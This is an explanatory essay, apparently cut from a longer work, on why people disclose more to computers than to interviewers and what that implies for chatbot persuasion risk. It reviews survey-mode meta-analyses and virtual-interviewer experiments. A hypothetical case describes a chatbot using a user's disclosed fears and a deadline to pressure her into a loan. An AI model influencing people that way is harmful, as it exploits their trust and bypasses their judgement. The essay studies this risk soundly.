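# Why people disclose more to machines, and what that means for AI persuasion risk

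## The argument from disclosure to influence, and its terms

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information about oneself. Since the 1960s, researchers have found that people often disclose more to a computer than to a human interviewer. This finding matters more now that chatbots can hold open-ended conversations about health, money and relationships. Today's chatbots usually run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The companies that run them may profit from what users later buy or do. Critics worry that such systems will have an unusual power to profile, persuade or manipulate people.

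### One case, four links

A hypothetical case illustrates the worry. A woman owes £14,000 on credit cards and sleeps about four hours a night. She has told neither her husband nor her sister. While asking a chatbot for help with a household budget, she mentions her debt and lack of sleep. Three weeks later she asks the same chatbot how to get through an early shift. It gives some ordinary advice about light and caffeine, says that money worries keep many people awake, and then names a particular debt-consolidation loan.

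The loan may be a good one. To get from this story to a general danger, four things have to be true:

1. People tell machines things that they would keep from other people.
2. The system, or the company that runs it, can store what they say and infer more from it.
3. Knowing these things about a person makes it easier to change what she believes or does.
4. Someone has a motive to use the knowledge in that way, and the freedom to do so.

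Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in the week the company began testing advertisements on ChatGPT. She made nearly the whole argument from disclosure to influence in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished in 2026 as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She wrote that users have generated an "archive of human candor", and that advertising built on it could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. The essay describes a potential for manipulation but does not measure how much the archive would add to an advertiser's influence, and everyday experience is a poor guide to that.

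Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, divide the process into smaller steps: a system observes a user, infers something about her, tailors its next answer, influences her, and updates on her reply. Because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, disclosure is part of the loop as well as its starting point. They give the example of a user who keeps coming back to discuss conflicts with other people, gets agreeable replies, and shares more each time, until the conversations reveal her relationships and insecurities. They offer this as a possible mechanism to test and state that existing studies do not establish the full loop.

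An argument with four links is less likely to hold than it seems. If each link has a 70% chance of holding and the links are independent, the whole argument has about a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too low, since a company with a strong motive will also spend money on storage, inference and persuasive skill. But the calculation shows why evidence for one link cannot replace evidence about the others.

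### Where the chain can break

Researchers measure self-disclosure by its amount, intimacy or honesty, and a disclosure can be high on one measure and low on another. One true sentence about a user's debts can be more intimate than pages about her commute. A machine's disclosure advantage is the extra self-disclosure it obtains compared with a human or a paper form asking the same things. The woman's confession does not demonstrate such an advantage, because although she hid her debts from her family, she might have told a debt adviser or a doctor just as readily. One reason to expect an advantage is social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good. People overstate their exercise and understate their drinking when somebody is there to form an opinion of them. If a machine seems to form no opinion, the bias should shrink.

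The argument still has some force even if people tell a chatbot no more than they would tell a human listener. If the chatbot's owner kept everything they said, the owner would have a record that no shop assistant has.

Disclosing information to a chatbot doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps it. Li and colleagues distinguish adapting within the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). In the invented case, the loan recommendation comes three weeks after the budget conversation. It can draw on that conversation only if the chatbot has a memory feature, which carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, or if the company feeds its records back in another way. If memory is off and the transcript has been deleted, the woman has still disclosed a great deal, but none of it can influence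 the recommendation.

Profiling means assembling or inferring a person's traits, circumstances and weaknesses from data about them, which storing a transcript does not by itself do. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines profiling more narrowly, as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict such things as economic situation, health, reliability and behaviour. The woman's debts bear on her economic situation and her insomnia on her health. Because the definition includes prediction, a system that estimated from her messages how likely she was to miss a payment would be profiling her, even though she never mentioned that risk. Li and colleagues caution, however, that language models' ability to draw such inferences does not mean that every assistant builds a profile.

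Once a system has a profile of a user, it can personalize, which means adapting what it says to the information it holds about that person, but this may not make it more persuasive. An indebted woman who sleeps badly may be convinced by the same argument as everyone else, such as a plain comparison of interest rates, in which case the profile adds nothing. A mistaken inference could make the appeal less convincing. Even if a profile makes no argument more convincing, it could still help a seller decide whom to approach and when. An experiment that compares tailored with untailored messages, but contacts everyone at the same moment, would not measure this effect.

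Persuasive skill may also not translate into real-world influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting someone's attention in the first place. This is a serious obstacle for a campaign chatbot that strangers have no reason to open, but a smaller one here, since the woman started the conversation herself and came back.

The remaining terms are motive and the freedom to act on it. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (2026) gives an example close to the invented case, in which a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore stress, habits and surroundings. For an ad-supported assistant, another consideration would be whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. Anthropic sells a chatbot without advertisements, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but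 the point about incentives holds regardless. Even a company with this motive may be unable to act on it if a law, a contract or its own rules keep advertisers away from conversations. The motive can also reduce the disclosure it depends on. Hitzig thinks people were candid partly because they believed they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. If she is right, users who notice an agenda may stop confiding.

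### The trust route

Confiding in a chatbot might also give it influence without a profile of the user. A person who tells a chatbot something she has told nobody else, and gets a kind answer, may come to trust it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats trust and rapport as a basis for both honest persuasion and manipulation, because people are more receptive to good arguments from a source they trust and easier for that source to mislead. Someone might take a loan the chatbot recommends because it had comforted her, whether or not the recommendation used anything she had told it.

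*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes both paths. Gausen, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, by which she means producing outputs that encourage users to treat the system as a social partner. She notes that these often combine. A system may persuade more effectively by drawing on the rapport it has built with a user (the trust path) or on what it has learned through the relationship (the personal knowledge path).

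Trust and disclosure may reinforce each other. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of such worries, lists the risk that human-like systems could create ways to exploit users' trust to obtain private information. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) extends this concern to lasting relationships in which preferences and perceptions change through mutual influence. If that happens, there may be no single piece of advice to examine, because what a user wants from a chatbot in the sixth month is partly a product of the first five.

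The difference between influence through personal knowledge and influence through trust matters for both safeguards and experiments. Deleting every transcript would cut off the first but could leave trust unchanged. An experiment that gives a chatbot a stranger's age and politics tests whether personal knowledge makes it more persuasive, but leaves the effect of trust largely untested. People may also confide in a machine for a reason that makes them less likely to trust its advice. If they confide because they think its opinion of them does not count, it is not obvious why they would give its opinion much weight when it recommends a loan.

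### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication. Plenty of it is welcome. The woman might be glad if somebody talked her into opening her bank statements. The argument from disclosure alarms people mainly because disclosure might lead to manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning.

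El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for AI-generated text that is likely to change or strengthen what a user believes, prefers or does. They define two forms of it. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the user's autonomy or the quality of their decision. When persuasion is contrasted with manipulation, it means the rational form, which works through reasons a person can inspect.

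Two versions of the loan recommendation illustrate the definitions. In the first, the chatbot explains that the loan would replace card debt at 24% interest with a single debt at 11%, that the fee is £300, that a free debt charity might find her something better, and that the lender pays for the recommendation. The reply uses her secret, but it is still rational persuasion because she can check each claim and turn the offer down.

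In the other version, the reply warns that she could lose her job after one more month like this, that her husband is bound to find the statements, and that the offer closes at midnight. She disclosed those fears herself, and the reply uses them to rush her into accepting before she compares rates. This is manipulation even if the midnight deadline is real. El-Sayed and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation and point out that taking advantage of someone's emotions doesn't have to create a false belief. Simon's shorter formulation, in which manipulation works by deceiving people, would not cover this reply if every statement in it were true.

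The use of personal information therefore does not distinguish the two replies. El-Sayed and colleagues rank six persuasive mechanisms by risk of harm, with personalization lowest and deception highest, though they invite others to contest the order. In their view, giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break is part of arguing well. But personalization can strengthen a manipulative tactic, as when fearmongering is aimed at a person prone to anxiety.

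The case is harder if the honest reply omits the sentence about the lender's payment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), building on the 2024 definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, so the edited reply no longer counts as rational persuasion. It is less certain whether it counts as manipulation. Everything in it is true and it applies no pressure, but leaving out the fact she would most want to know comes close to misrepresentation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body.

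Both papers also distinguish harm caused by the process of influence from harm caused by its outcome. On this view, manipulating the woman into a good loan still wrongs her because it bypasses her judgement, while honest persuasion may lead her to take a bad loan. This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, many of which record only how much people's opinions or choices changed. A large change does not prove manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of such change "persuasive efficacy" because it may result from honest arguments, manipulative ones or a mixture.

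### How to read the effect sizes

Two units recur in experiments on disclosure and persuasion. The standardized effect, written *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean:

*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a chatbot asks one group personal questions, a human asks another group the same questions, and raters score the intimacy of the answers from 1 to 7. The chatbot-interviewed group averages 4.4 and the human-interviewed group 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. The difference between the averages is 0.4, so *d* = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

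By convention, an effect size (*d*) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology, which would put 0.5 between medium and large. The same effect looks less impressive when individuals are compared. *Investigative Interviewing Research* calculates that at *d* = 0.5 the two groups still overlap by about 80%, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small effects can still be important when the outcome is grave. Lakens gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide rates with a *d* of 0.1.

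A study's design can also change *d*. When the same people go through both conditions, some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If people's two scores correlate at 0.8, this method gives a *d* of about 0.79 for the 0.4-point gap above, although the behaviour is the same.

The other unit is the percentage point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people agreed with political statements before and after a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It defined the persuasive effect as the average final score of people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, minus the average final score of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If both groups start at 52, and the first ends at 58 while the control group drops to 50, the effect is 8 percentage points,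 even though the first group moved by only 6. Everyone may have moved by 8 points relative to the control group, or a few people by much more, so the effect doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. With a standard deviation of 25, the same effect would be a *d* of 0.32.

A percentage point is easier to picture when the outcome is yes or no. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots try to get people to sign petitions, so one percentage point is one extra signer in every hundred people. If 30% sign after the conversation and 24% sign without it, the effect is 6 percentage points, or a 25% relative increase. Both figures are correct, but the relative increase makes the effect sound larger.

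With either unit, what an effect size measures depends on the comparison group. Suppose a chatbot with no information about its users shifts opinion by 5 points compared with no conversation, and a chatbot with their personal details shifts it by 6. The personal details added 1 point. Quoting 6 points as the effect of personal data wrongly includes the 5 that the conversation produced without that data.

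## What people admit to a computer, a person and a sheet of paper

The comparison group matters just as much when the outcome is disclosure. People may disclose much more on a computer form than to an interviewer, but hardly more than on paper. Survey researchers have run both comparisons since the late 1960s, mostly because they wanted accurate figures on drinking, drug use, sex and crime and suspected that people were misreporting them. They use the term "mode effect" for a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than by its content.

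### Why surveys handed over the keyboard

People often hide embarrassing things from interviewers. Turner, Ku and colleagues (*Science*, 1998) cite an estimate that women reported only 35% of US abortions in face-to-face interviews. Sex surveys also show misreporting. If nobody has partners from outside the group, men's and women's total numbers of heterosexual partners should be equal, because every pairing counts once on each side, but the men's total is consistently higher. In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Tourangeau and Smith (1996) think the most likely reason is that men overstate their totals and women leave partners out. Such errors became more serious with the AIDS epidemic, because the risk of infection depended on the behaviour that people misreported.

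Computer-assisted self-interviewing was one response. An interviewer still visits the home, but hands the respondent a laptop to read the questions and type the answers. In Tourangeau and Smith's version, the interviewer entered an identification number, gave brief instructions and then did paperwork. The interviewer was instructed not to look at the screen and to listen only for beeps that signalled a problem. The first few questions were practice. Each question appeared alone on the screen, and the respondent could go back to an earlier one or refuse to answer.

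In the audio version, people also hear a recording of each question through earphones while the text is on the screen. This helps people who read poorly and keeps the question private as well as the answer.

Tourangeau and Smith describe a 1984 study in which people reported about 35% more drinking to a computer than to an interviewer, and a 1977 study of men in treatment who reported 30% more to a computer than to medical staff. These comparisons can't separate the effect of removing the interviewer from the effect of adding a computer. A study at a genitourinary clinic also used a paper form. Patients reported the fewest symptoms to physicians, clearly more on paper, and more again on the computer.

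### One question asked three ways

Tourangeau and Smith's own experiment used laptops running the same software throughout and varied who operated them. In 1994 they sampled adults aged 18 to 45 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and randomly assigned households to three conditions. In the first, an interviewer read the questions aloud from the screen and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the questions and typed the answers themselves. In the third, they also heard a recording of the questions.

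When an interviewer asked people whether they had ever used marijuana, 47 of 105 (44.8%) said yes. Among people who answered on a computer themselves, 65 of 112 (58.0%) said yes, a mode effect of 13.2 percentage points. An analyst who had only the interviewer's data would have missed more than a fifth of the people willing to admit it on a computer.

With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that gap (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about zero to 26 points. The gap between the interviewer and the audio version is more secure, at 21.5 points with an interval from about 8 to 35. Other questions gave a similar picture:

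| Percentage reporting the behaviour | Interviewer asks | Computer | Computer with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, ever | 44.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| Cocaine, ever | 11.3 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Oral sex, past five years | 51.5 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| Anal sex, past five years | 4.8 | 9.8 | 20.2 |

The cocaine differences could be due to chance. About 57% of eligible people took part, with nearly the same rate in each condition, so one method is unlikely to have attracted more candid people. The audio group had more people with postgraduate education, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusions.

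The answers about sexual partners are more revealing than the drug figures because the embarrassing answer is different for men and women. Women reported 1.24 times as many lifetime partners on the silent computer as to an interviewer, while men reported 0.90 times as many. Social desirability bias would produce this pattern if women feel pressure to give low numbers and men high ones. The pattern was strongest among respondents who had just read statements disapproving of casual sex, and weak among the rest. The men's lower numbers on the computer may have been more honest, even though they would count as less disclosure if disclosure were measured by counting admissions.

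### The 1996 meta-analysis

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments that appeared between 1969 and 1994. A meta-analysis of this kind converts each experiment's result into an effect size and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The mean effect was *d* = 0.33 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), so a random person from the computer group would disclose more than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time.

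The experiments' results varied too much for one number to describe them all. When Weisband and Kiesler removed six outlying studies, the remaining 33 were reasonably consistent, with a mean of 0.21. That is probably the better guide to a typical experiment, since the higher figure depends on those six outliers.

They also defined disclosure broadly, with measures ranging from criminal records to consumers' complaints. *Articles included in meta-analysis* (1996), the list of the studies they used, includes studies of psychiatric interviews and workplace attitude surveys, and at least four papers on a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. So a shift in someone's score on a personality scale could count as disclosure alongside an admission of drug use.

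The subgroup averages are more informative than the overall mean. The computer's advantage averaged 0.62 in 15 comparisons with a face-to-face interview and 0.20 in 30 comparisons with a paper form. The effect was 0.35 for measures of sensitive information and 0.16 for other measures. It was larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. People who sat alone at the computer seemed to disclose more than people who had company (0.26 against 0.15), but that difference may be due to chance.

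The effect also shrank over time, although unevenly. It averaged 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991. From 1992 to 1994 it was significantly lower than 0.44 but did not disappear. The early studies had asked more sensitive questions and included more patients, which would inflate their results, but Weisband and Kiesler still found differences between periods when they looked only at sensitive measures or only at patients.

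They had expected a decline because they thought people who knew little about computers did not see the risk of telling them things. If so, students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults, should have shown a smaller effect. Their effect was instead larger (0.29 against 0.16), though the difference was not statistically significant. The decline may have a simpler explanation, which is that early programs often prevented people from changing an answer. People who wrote too much on paper could cross it out, but on an early computer what they typed stayed in the data and counted as disclosure.

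Even so, Weisband and Kiesler warned that if people let down their guard with a computer because they have a false sense of privacy, the world has found an "easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". They were comparing it with difficult or expensive alternatives, such as lie detectors and telephone interviews. They expected the cheap method to attract marketers and website developers, as well as researchers and therapists.

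The warning applies only if people were under an illusion, which the meta-analysis did not test and pooling effect sizes cannot show. But the point about cost holds even if the effect is small. A *d* of 0.2 is a small change in any one person's answers, but a company can send the same form to another million people for almost nothing. Weisband and Kiesler also doubted that stronger warnings on the form would fix the problem. In one earlier survey, computer scientists had disclosed even more on a computer than other people did, which suggested to Weisband and Kiesler that people grow used to risks they know about.

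### The computer against paper

To isolate the computer's effect, an experiment has to compare computer and paper surveys that respondents fill in themselves. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) is a meta-analysis restricted to such experiments. It covers 460 effect sizes from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants. The surveys dated from 1991 to 2010 and were all anonymous.

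They divided the proportion of people who admitted a behaviour on a computer by the proportion who admitted it on paper. They call the result an odds ratio, which is a different quantity, but the two are almost equal for uncommon behaviours. The average was 1.19 (confidence interval about 1.11 to 1.28), so if 10% of people admit something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer. A standard conversion puts this at a *d* of roughly 0.1, half the effect Weisband and Kiesler had found when comparing computers with paper.

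The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drink, tobacco and drugs. It was 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for having been abused or having attempted suicide, but the data for these two categories were also consistent with no effect. Among the behaviours that Gnambs and Kaspar could rank by sensitivity, effects were larger for the more sensitive ones, such as heroin or cocaine use, than for smoking or drinking. Audio made no difference, contrary to the pattern in Cook County. Audio may help mainly people who struggle to read, and the pooled studies may have included too few of them.

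An earlier meta-analysis, by Richman and colleagues in 1999, found only small and generally non-significant advantages for computers over paper, according to Gnambs and Kaspar. But it dealt mainly with personality traits and with scales that measure social desirability bias itself, and it left out web and audio surveys. The two results are compatible, because people have less to hide when rating how sociable they are than when answering a question about cocaine.

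Later data also don't show a steady decline. For American samples, Gnambs and Kaspar estimated the ratio at 1.25 in 1995, 1.08 in 2000 and 1.19 in 2005. They suggest that the novelty of computers had made surveys seem important and legitimate, that the effect faded as the novelty did, and that web surveys then revived it. The year of the survey explained only about 13% of the variation between samples, so this is best treated as a guess. The estimates are still a reason not to extrapolate the 1996 decline to zero.

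Averages around 1.2 can hide much larger effects on rare and heavily stigmatized behaviour. Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males to answer on paper or by audio computer-assisted self-interview. Reported rates of male-male sex, injection drug use and sex with people who injected drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group. Gnambs and Kaspar included this trial in their average. In Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998), Rosalind Brannigan of the policy group Drug Strategies said that, if the result was correct, all the statistics behind national policy could be underestimates. The article also mentions that boys who read poorly find a paper form harder than the audio interview.

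People sometimes also admit less on a computer than on paper. Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998), in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, questioned 368 adolescents in Minnesota about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse. Those who answered on paper reported most of these at higher rates than those who used computers, and the computer users who sat closest to other students reported the least. A neighbour can read an upright screen more easily than a sheet of paper on a desk. Gnambs and Kaspar's analysis also suggests that computers offer less advantage when other people are present. Their model predicts a ratio of 1.61 when people take the survey alone and 1.18 when they take it in a group.

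### Whether more disclosure is truer disclosure

Most of this research assumes that a higher rate of admission is a more accurate one. This is reasonable for abortion and smoking, because outside evidence shows that people under-report them. Gnambs and Kaspar note that surveys have found smoking rates up to 9 percentage points lower than biological tests did. But only a check against something other than the respondent's word can confirm that a higher rate reflects more honest answers.

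Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about flattering and unflattering parts of their academic careers, then checked the answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated voice on the telephone, or a web form. Graduates who used the web form reported more sensitive information, and reported it more accurately, than those who spoke to a human interviewer. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's summary of the findings, graduates were less likely to conceal bad grades or a low average.

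Kreuter and colleagues could also use the records to check whether different kinds of people had responded to each version, which most mode experiments cannot do. Answers to the automated telephone voice were more accurate than those given to a human interviewer but less accurate than those on the web form. The automated voice involved no human interviewer either, so removing the person cannot fully explain the web form's accuracy. However, the sample is narrow, and a poor grade is less sensitive than a crime or an addiction.

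Gnambs and Kaspar cite two studies that checked people's answers about more serious matters. In one, answers about risky sex predicted sexually transmitted infections better when people gave them to a computer that read the questions aloud than when they gave them to an interviewer. In the other, biological drug tests agreed better with answers given on a computer than with answers given on paper, although that comparison was only descriptive.

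There is also evidence that a computer can make answers less accurate. *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* reports an experiment near Mombasa, Kenya, in which 139 female and 259 male sex workers joining an HIV trial answered the same questionnaire both by audio computer and face to face. Most differences were in the expected direction. Among the men, 10.8% reported injecting drugs when answering by computer and 2.3% in person. But 49.3% of the women reported by computer that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% in person. Many of them probably misheard or misread a question about paying as one about being paid, since it is hard to believe that so many had paid for sex and hid it from the interviewer.

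The same respondents reported sex work, anal sex and sex between men, the behaviours for which the trial had recruited them, less often on the computer than to an interviewer. Some may have exaggerated to the interviewer to qualify, or pressed the wrong key on the computer, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An interviewer can notice when someone is confused and help. In Zambia, people interviewed for *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health* doubted that girls would be more truthful just because they were alone with the questions. They thought that some girls were unfamiliar with the tablets and avoided asking for help in case the research assistants judged them to be slow.

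Confusion matters most for rare behaviour, because random answers push low rates upwards. Suppose that 1% of a group has injected drugs and everybody is honest, but 4% of the group answer yes or no at random. The reported rate will be:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% = 2.96%

That is nearly three times the true rate, even though nobody has confided anything. Random answering probably doesn't explain the result of Turner and colleagues' trial, because it would have to be much more common with audio than on paper, and audio should make the questions easier to follow. But the possibility is a reason to trust a 20% increase in reports of a common behaviour more than a tripling in reports of a rare one, unless somebody has checked the answers.

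Most of the extra disclosure is probably real when people understand the questions and have privacy. Checks against records and tests support this, but there are few of them. Anonymity can also make people careless. Gnambs and Kaspar cite work in which anonymous respondents admitted to more bad behaviour but described their behaviour less accurately.

### The missing person and the machine

The cleanest way to separate the effect of the interviewer from that of the computer is to vary them independently. Tourangeau and Smith knew of only one study that had done so, by Jobe and colleagues, with 1,000 women in Chicago. Some women answered an interviewer and others answered alone, with either paper or a computer used in each group. Answering alone clearly increased the reporting of sexual behaviour, while using a computer had little effect.

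Pooled results suggest a somewhat larger effect of the computer itself. Weisband and Kiesler's figure of 0.62 for the computer's advantage over an interviewer combines the effects of removing the interviewer and of using a computer instead of paper. Their figure of 0.20 for its advantage over paper reflects only the second change. If the two sets of studies were otherwise alike, which is doubtful, the computer would account for about a third of the total.

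Gnambs and Kaspar report that in an earlier review of seven studies, people admitted drug use a median of 1.3 times as often when they filled in the answers themselves as when they answered an interviewer, close to the 1.29 for marijuana in Cook County. Using a computer instead of paper raised admissions by a further factor of 1.08 in that review and 1.19 in Gnambs and Kaspar's own estimate. If 20% of people would admit drug use to an interviewer, removing the interviewer would add 6 points, bringing the figure to 26% on paper, and using a computer would add another 2 to 5 points, bringing it to between 28% and 31%.

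These estimates come from different populations and decades, and they do not agree closely. All of them attribute most of the extra disclosure to the absence of an interviewer, with about two-thirds as a reasonable central guess. The computer itself contributes a larger share for the most stigmatized behaviour, and its effect can be negative in a crowded room.

Customers may admit a good deal more to a company that replaces a human adviser with a machine, but a company that already uses a private web form has had most of that gain. Unlike every computer in these experiments, a chatbot replies. This restores some of the sense of being with someone that the form had removed, and could undo part of the advantage.

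## Virtual interviewers and chatbots compared with human listeners

A conversational machine might also draw people out as a good human interviewer does, by nodding, expressing sympathy and asking for more detail. To test this, some researchers have compared such machines with human listeners, and others have compared them with forms. The best-known experiment compared how people responded to the same machine when it was described to them differently.

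### The same interviewer under two descriptions

The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California built a virtual human called Ellie, an animated woman on a screen who interviews people aloud about their mental health. According to *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, the interview opens with easy questions, such as where the person comes from, moves on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with something cheerful. Ellie can also ask follow-up questions, nod, and say "I'm sorry to hear that".

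In some interviews, software controlled Ellie throughout. In others, an operator in another room decided when Ellie should speak, nod or ask a follow-up question, using the same library of responses. Researchers call this second approach a Wizard of Oz method. Separately, the team told some participants that Ellie used artificial intelligence. They told the others that Ellie was like a puppet, and that a colleague next door would see and hear them and conduct the conversation through it.

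The team varied what people were told about who controlled the interviewer independently of who actually controlled it. Some people thought they were alone with a machine while an operator listened, and others thought a stranger was listening while software ran the whole interview. This design lets the team separate the effect of belief from the effect of the technology.

The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classifieds website Craigslist. They excluded 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant had been told, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled Ellie. That left 154 people, nine of whom were dropped from the analysis because the software had failed. By subtraction, about 64 people, more than a quarter of those recruited, must have been excluded for a wrong answer. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the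 start, but excluding these people afterwards makes the comparison less reliable.

After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of disclosure, with items about, for example, being afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, which means trying to make oneself look good.

| Average score | Told "computer" | Told "human" | Operator in control | Software in control |
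|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of disclosure | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid and did less to manage their image. Whether software or a human operator actually ran the system made no detectable difference to either score. It affected only usability ratings, which were higher with the operator, probably because the software made more mistakes.

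Gratch and colleagues report a *d* of 0.75 for fear, which would be a large effect, but their test statistic and averages imply about 0.39, close to the 0.37 they report for impression management. The sample is so small that the data for fear are compatible with effects from about 0.05 to 0.73. The wording of the fear questionnaire also slightly favours the computer, since worrying about what an interviewer notices makes little sense if you think nobody is there. The impression-management scale is better evidence because it measures the tendency indirectly.

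Neither questionnaire records what people disclosed, but a second paper by Lucas and colleagues covers this. The university announced it in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, study says* (Abrams, 2014). A researcher analysed videos of the interviews, which included questions about guilt and about events people wished they could erase from memory. Participants who believed that Ellie was automated were more open, and their faces showed more intense sadness.

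The two papers almost certainly report different measures from one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations. Both describe 239 adults recruited through Craigslist, use the same design, and quote identical remarks from participants.

The experiment shows that people relax when they believe no one is listening, even if someone is. A company could benefit from that belief while its staff read the conversations. Abrams introduces the result as showing that a computer is better than any person at getting patients to open up, but the experiment didn't test that, because every participant talked to the same animated character and none talked to a doctor in person. The human in the comparison was an unseen stranger, and one participant complained about this, saying, "I don't even know these people."

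The effect may not last, either. Gratch and colleagues mention a doctoral thesis in which patients used a health-tracking system repeatedly. Social desirability bias grew among patients who interacted with a virtual human and shrank among those who used a text-based system.

### Soldiers' symptoms

The same institute later compared a virtual human with a form. The US military screens returning troops with a questionnaire whose answers go into their health records, where a sign of post-traumatic stress disorder might harm their careers. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) used the questionnaire's three yes-or-no questions on the disorder, which cover unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard.

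Their first study included 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan, but technical failures excluded five of them. The other 24 filled out the official form and an anonymous version on a computer, and also spoke with a virtual human who worked the questions into a longer conversation. Two coders classified each spoken answer as a yes or a no and agreed every time.

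The 24 soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual human, which corresponds to totals of 6, 8 and 19 yes answers. The difference between the virtual human and the anonymous form was statistically significant, but it was only 11 answers.

Anonymity alone had surprisingly little effect. Lucas and colleagues cite an earlier military study in which anonymous respondents reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms, but that study compared volunteers with a larger group, and the volunteers may have differed to begin with. A sample of 24 is too small to settle whether anonymity alone increases disclosure.

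The questions also differed. The questions on the form were about the after-effects of an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that it had caused symptoms in the past month. The virtual human asked about any bad dreams, or any recent times when the soldier felt jumpy. More people could say yes to the virtual human's questions, regardless of who asked them.

A second study removed this problem by using the virtual human's wording on the anonymous form as well. The 126 current and former service members reported an average of 1.21 symptoms in conversation and 1.05 on the form. The gap of 0.16, or about one extra symptom for every six people, was down from 0.46 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

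The result was clearer among people who had scored low on a separate symptom checklist. They reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the virtual human and 0.17 on the form, while those with high scores reported almost the same number in both. Lucas and colleagues suggest that virtual interviewers could find people whom ordinary screening misses. That is possible, but people who reported almost no symptoms on the form could report many more to the virtual human and hardly any fewer.

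Everyone in both studies completed the anonymous form before the conversation, so the form may have started them thinking about their symptoms. People are also likely to say more in response to an open question than on a form where they can just answer "no". Lucas and colleagues acknowledge both problems but still credit the virtual human's rapport, the feeling of connection that its nods and sympathy are meant to create. If they are right, conversation encourages disclosure in a way that anonymity alone does not. Testing this would require asking people the same open questions with and without the sympathy, and varying whether the form or the conversation came first.

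### Typing to a partner called a chatbot

Ho, Hancock and Miner's 2018 experiment came close to the experience of typing to a faceless chatbot. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, everyone talked to a human partner, but the researchers told some participants that the partner was a chatbot. They used human partners because chatbots at the time could not respond well to emotional disclosures. Participants discussed either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day.

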